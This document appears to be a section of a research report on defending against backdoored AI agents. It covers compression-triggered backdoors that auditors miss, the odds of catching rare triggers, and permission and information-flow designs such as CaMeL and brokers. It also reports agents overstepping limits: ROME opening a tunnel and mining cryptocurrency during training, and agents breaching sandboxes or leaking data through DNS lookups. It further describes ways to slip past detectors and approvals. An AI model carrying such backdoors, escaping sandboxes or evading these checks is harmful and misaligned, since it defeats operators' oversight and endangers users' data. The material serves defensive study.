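Two checkpoints may compress to the same backdoored model even though one behaves well at full precision and the other has an active backdoor. An attacker can publish the well-behaved one and wait for users to compress it.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, built backdoors that activate only after compression into six tool-calling models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The payloads were an extra tool call, a planted value in an otherwise correct call, and a biased recommendation. At full precision, the attack success rate was 0% for every model and payload, even with the trigger present. After compression, it was between 76% and 100%, using the most effective of three compression formats for each model and payload. An auditor who tested the published full-precision version with the trigger would therefore have found nothing.

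Liu and Yan also found no obvious sign of the backdoor in the weights. Four statistics, such as the share of weights close to a rounding boundary, were almost the same in the clean and backdoored checkpoints. The backdoor changed the weights by about 3% of their overall size, spread over hundreds of millions of them, and left the last third of the layers unchanged. The Lazarus detector reads only the last layer, so it would give the backdoored checkpoint the same score as the original.

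The attack's success depended on how the user compressed the model. The most effective of the three formats varied by model and payload. Two other compression methods gave attack success rates of 87% and 0%. An auditor who tests one compressed version can't assume that the others are safe.

Liu and Yan recommend running the same checkpoint at full precision and in every format the company might use, then comparing the behaviour. This still works best with a trigger, but one of their trials suggests that a careful tester might not always need it. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model at full precision and in a four-bit format, and offered it four tools, including the one the attack was meant to call. The four-bit version made the planted call in all ten runs of an ordinary request that didn't contain the trigger, while the full-precision version never made it.

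The main tests had missed this misfire because the tool wasn't on the model's tool list, so they recorded no unwanted calls to it on harmless requests. A company should therefore test the compressed model with the same tools the model will have once deployed.

Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of where a model came from and how it has changed, which would reveal an edit made after signing. Such records wouldn't have exposed the difference between the two servers in Liu and Yan's trial, because both loaded the same file and only the compression setting differed.

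## Sandboxes, permissions and logs

A buyer who can't clear a model by inspecting its weights can still run it in a sandbox, with the same tools and compression setting it will have in real use. Before release, companies use sandboxes to test the agent where it can do no harm. After release, they use them to limit what the agent can reach, so that a backdoor does less damage if it activates. A rare trigger undermines the testing much more than it undermines the limits on access.

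### What clean test runs can rule out

Suppose again that a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 tasks. If testers draw n tasks at random from the same kind of work, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n.

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 100,000 tasks, testing an agent on 10,000 tasks has a 9.5% chance of activating the backdoor. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 tasks, or 600,000 if the backdoor works in only half of the runs that contain its trigger. A company that then uses the agent for a million tasks will encounter the trigger about ten times.

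The 10,000 clean runs are evidence that ordinary failures are rare, since these occur about as often in testing as in use. If the agent misbehaved at random in more than 0.03% of tasks, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it. The runs are only weak evidence against a backdoor, because the attacker chooses the condition that triggers it and can pick one that tests are unlikely to include, such as a real customer's name when the test records are invented.

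Testers cannot set off a date trigger before its date unless they change the clock. The credential-stealing agent in *Sleeper Cell* waited for a particular year, so one run with the clock set to each of the next ten years might have exposed it. Covering the same period for a trigger tied to a single day would take about 3,650 runs, and those runs could all miss a trigger that also required a certain customer. The false date also has to match everywhere the agent might look, including its instructions and the files it opens.

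A test can also miss a backdoor because of the environment it runs in. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, built a backdoor that activated only when the model had access to a command line, so the model behaved normally in chat. Matsuoka argues that a chat test therefore can't certify a model for use in an agent. Tests of agent skills have the same problem, so *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) fills its sandbox with realistic files, fake credentials and saved state. Without these, many malicious skills behave normally.

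### Four limits on the office agent

Limits on what an agent can do apply equally whether it has a backdoor, has followed an injected instruction or has made a mistake, so they work without detecting the trigger. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network can't contact its attacker, whatever its weights contain. An agent without outside access also couldn't reach the server that Lai and colleagues used to amplify a backdoor. The short command planted by Lazarus could do only what the agent's permissions allowed.

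But most useful agents need some access. The office agent from the first section has to read the accounts system and send mail. The table shows how four kinds of limit might stop it from leaking a customer's record, and how each could fail.

| Limit | Rule for the office agent | How the leak could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist | It may contact only the accounts system and the mail server | The mail server delivers to any address |
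| Narrow credentials | It may read invoice amounts and due dates, but not full customer records | The attacker wants the invoices |
| Human approval | An employee must approve each message to a new outside address | The employee approves without checking |
| Information-flow rule | Data from a customer's record may go only to that customer | The agent signals the data indirectly, for example through the timing of its requests |

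Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, but they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations in the test. Such instructions are even less useful with a backdoored model. Haryati and Zychlinski ran 20 trials with system prompts designed to suppress the planted behaviour, and it occurred in all of them.

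Fixed permissions are often too broad for a particular task. *Progent* (2025) has a language model read the user's request and write rules for which tools the agent may call, and with what arguments. The model can propose new rules during the run. The system applies them automatically if they allow only calls that the current rules already allow. Any other change needs approval.

Progent cut the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. Only 6% of the rule changes widened the agent's permissions, and the experimenters approved all of those automatically to simulate a careless user. However, the main tests used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. If that model had a backdoor, it might write a rule that permitted its own payload. A separate, trusted model could write the rules.

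### CaMeL with a backdoored planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an information-flow design meant to stop prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe how it divides the work:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step of the task. It does not read untrusted documents or messages.
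2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return data in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and carries the label over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

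If someone hides "email this file to me" in an invoice, only the quarantined model reads that text. The planner has already written the program, so the text can't add a step that sends mail. Untrusted data can still select among the branches that the plan already contains, but it can't create new ones (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The labels cover the data in those steps. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an email can go to an address taken from an untrusted message only if the email's subject and body contain nothing untrusted.

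This protection assumes that the planner hasn't been compromised. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, states that its attacker can't access or manipulate the planner. A backdoored planner could write the leak into the program from the start, and keeping untrusted text away from the planner wouldn't prevent it.

The interpreter would still check each tool call, because it doesn't depend on the planner's weights. If the policy allowed a customer's data to go only to that customer, the interpreter would block the leak. A policy that checked only for untrusted values might let it through, because the planner could write the attacker's address directly into the program, and the interpreter would probably treat that address as trusted.

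CaMeL would also keep some triggers from reaching the planner. In the office example, the trigger is a customer's name in the accounts system, and the planner finishes writing its program before the interpreter queries that system. The name might still reach the quarantined model. If that model had the same backdoor, it could return false data, but it couldn't call a tool. A trigger in the employee's request or the list of available tools would still reach the planner.

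These conclusions are inferred from CaMeL's design, since there seems to be no published test of it with a backdoored planner. Such a test should include indirect leaks. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless request a secret number of times, so that anyone who can count the requests learns the secret. An injection can exploit such a loop only if the plan already contains one, but a backdoored planner could add one. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL also does not prevent harmful combinations of individually permitted data flows.

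The strict rules can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, and Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to the way it treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose letting an agent read low-risk data after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and reserving the strictest checks for actions such as payments and outgoing mail. Users should also be less likely to approve prompts by reflex if they see fewer of them.

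### Tests of hostile agents and skills

Very few experiments have put a backdoored agent under limits like these. There is also little research on containment in general. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in their review, of which 48 were meant to contain an attack. Across safeguards of all kinds, they found tests of only 278 of the 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard, and they rated the protection as strong in 32.

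In the closest experiment, Haryati and Zychlinski put a backdoor in the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and ran it in a sandbox that blocked all outside traffic except domain-name lookups. The agent still leaked a planted secret through the lookups. When the researchers allowed lookups only for approved domains, the leak stopped, and the refused requests became a warning sign. The result is encouraging for tight network limits, but it covers only one model and one payload.

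In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) used malicious skills from public datasets as a substitute for a backdoored model. They ran the skills on real agent frameworks, with fake secrets and receiving servers that they controlled. They compared a fixed allowlist with rules written for each task that specified who should receive the result, what kind of content was valid and how much the agent could send.

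| Limit | Attempted attacks that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed allowlist | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| Rules for each task | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist failed because many attacks sent data to a destination the company already used, sometimes the task's own recipient. The task rules could block a second message to that recipient after the agent delivered its report.

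The perfect score is uncertain because it seems to rest on few attempts. The reported percentages and significance tests are consistent with about eight attempted attacks under the allowlist and seven under the task rules. With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 35%. The checking software could also read the legitimate reports, while the malicious skills encrypted their traffic, which made the two easier to tell apart. The experimenters specified the correct recipient and amount for every task, which would be hard to do for open-ended office work.

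Protection also depends on the point at which software checks an action. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that gives each skill explicit permissions and checks them whenever the agent tries to use it. In a smaller test by Gao and colleagues, SkillGuard let data out in 22.2% of the runs with malicious skills, compared with 33.3% without protection. It judged commands by the capability they used rather than by where they sent data. A check on the network connection can identify the destination even when a script makes the connection.

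In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) scripted 74 attacks, assuming that the attacker had complete control of a coding agent. In Commey's design, the agent runs in a sandbox and must send every request for a file, command or network connection through a program called a broker. The broker works out what a request will affect before deciding whether to allow it. For example, an allowlist might approve a harmless-looking file name that links to a password file, whereas the broker checks the file the link points to.

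| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 |
| Allowlist and a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| Broker and a sandbox for the whole agent | 2, with 14 more held for approval |

If a careless reviewer approved everything, the last figure could rise to 16. The two attacks that succeeded outright disguised a secret in traffic to an approved address. In ordinary work, the agent still completed 43 of 46 single operations, but only four of seven longer workflows. A simulated reviewer granted all eight approvals that the single operations required, so the test doesn't show how well a person would judge the requests.

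An approval also has to match exactly what the agent then does. In an early version of Commey's system, a reviewer could approve reading one file, and the agent could then point the file name to a different file. Jing found a similar flaw, in which the agent replaced an approved script before it ran. Both systems now tie each approval to the specific content or object, and the agent can use each approval only once.

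Jing also treated the agent itself as hostile, in a benchmark of 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with direct execution and 30.8% with policy checks and controlled approvals. Adding an operating-system sandbox cut the success rate to 7.7%, while the system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The 7.7% figure is partly based on predictions of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks in the real sandbox, the overall rate was almost the same (7.6%), but many individual attacks had different outcomes from those predicted.

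Scripted attacks are reasonable evidence about backdoors because these limits depend on the requested action, not the reason for it. A backdoored model that makes the same tool call should get the same decision. The scripts may be harder to stop than a simple backdoor, because they were designed to get around particular rules, while a backdoor with a fixed payload can't adapt. But the results don't cover payloads that nobody scripted, and loosening the rules to make an agent more useful can let attacks succeed again. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes this as the central trade-off for defences based on permissions. Its own runtime guard, which it contrasts with strict permission checks, reduced the success rate of malicious skills from 30.0% to 7.8% during tuning.

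### How Alibaba noticed ROME's network activity

Logs can reveal actions that no one thought to test for. Alibaba's technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an example from the reinforcement learning of ROME, an agent for coding and other multi-step work. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

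The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the unusual traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone connect back into the server. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither action was part of any assigned task or needed to complete one.

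ROME had no known backdoor, and the team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The incident still matters for backdoors because the firewall flagged the connections regardless of why the agent made them, and would have flagged the same traffic from an agent whose backdoor had been triggered. The training curves had shown no sign of the problem, and the task prompts contained nothing suspicious.

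A backdoor could be much harder to spot this way. Mining produces sustained traffic, and ROME's violations recurred often enough for the team to match them with particular episodes. The office agent might send a single record through the company's own mail server, which a firewall that reports only forbidden connections would not flag.

The incident also shows that having a sandbox policy doesn't always prevent a breach. The same report says that Alibaba's training system could restrict each sandbox's network access, but its account of the incident doesn't explain whether those restrictions were active at the time or why they didn't stop the tunnel.

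### When isolation fails

Other cases in 2026 had different causes. Zeng and colleagues report that in July, OpenAI's agents bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Haryati and Zychlinski describe an OpenAI research agent that reached an outside chatbot through its sandbox's domain-name lookups, the same kind of gap their own backdoor used.

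None of these cases was a backdoor either, so they aren't evidence of how often backdoors occur or how well anyone detects them. But they show that a company can't assume its sandbox is closed. An operator can check by trying to reach forbidden addresses from inside it, and repeat this whenever the configuration changes. The operator can also put fake credentials in the sandbox and treat any attempt to send them out as a warning, since no legitimate task should do that.

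Logs should record what crosses the sandbox boundary and be stored where the agent can't alter them, because the agent's own output may be wrong. In five of the 25 runs in which Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoor was supposed to send data, the command timed out without reporting success, although the request had already gone out.

Jing found that a log can also lose entries by accident. When two processes wrote to the same file at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Gao and colleagues addressed deliberate changes by linking the records cryptographically, so that altering or removing one leaves a visible break. They could recompute all 3,009 decisions in their logs from the records alone. In 8,400 audits of logs that they had altered, shortened or swapped, their checker never wrongly certified that the agent had followed its rules.
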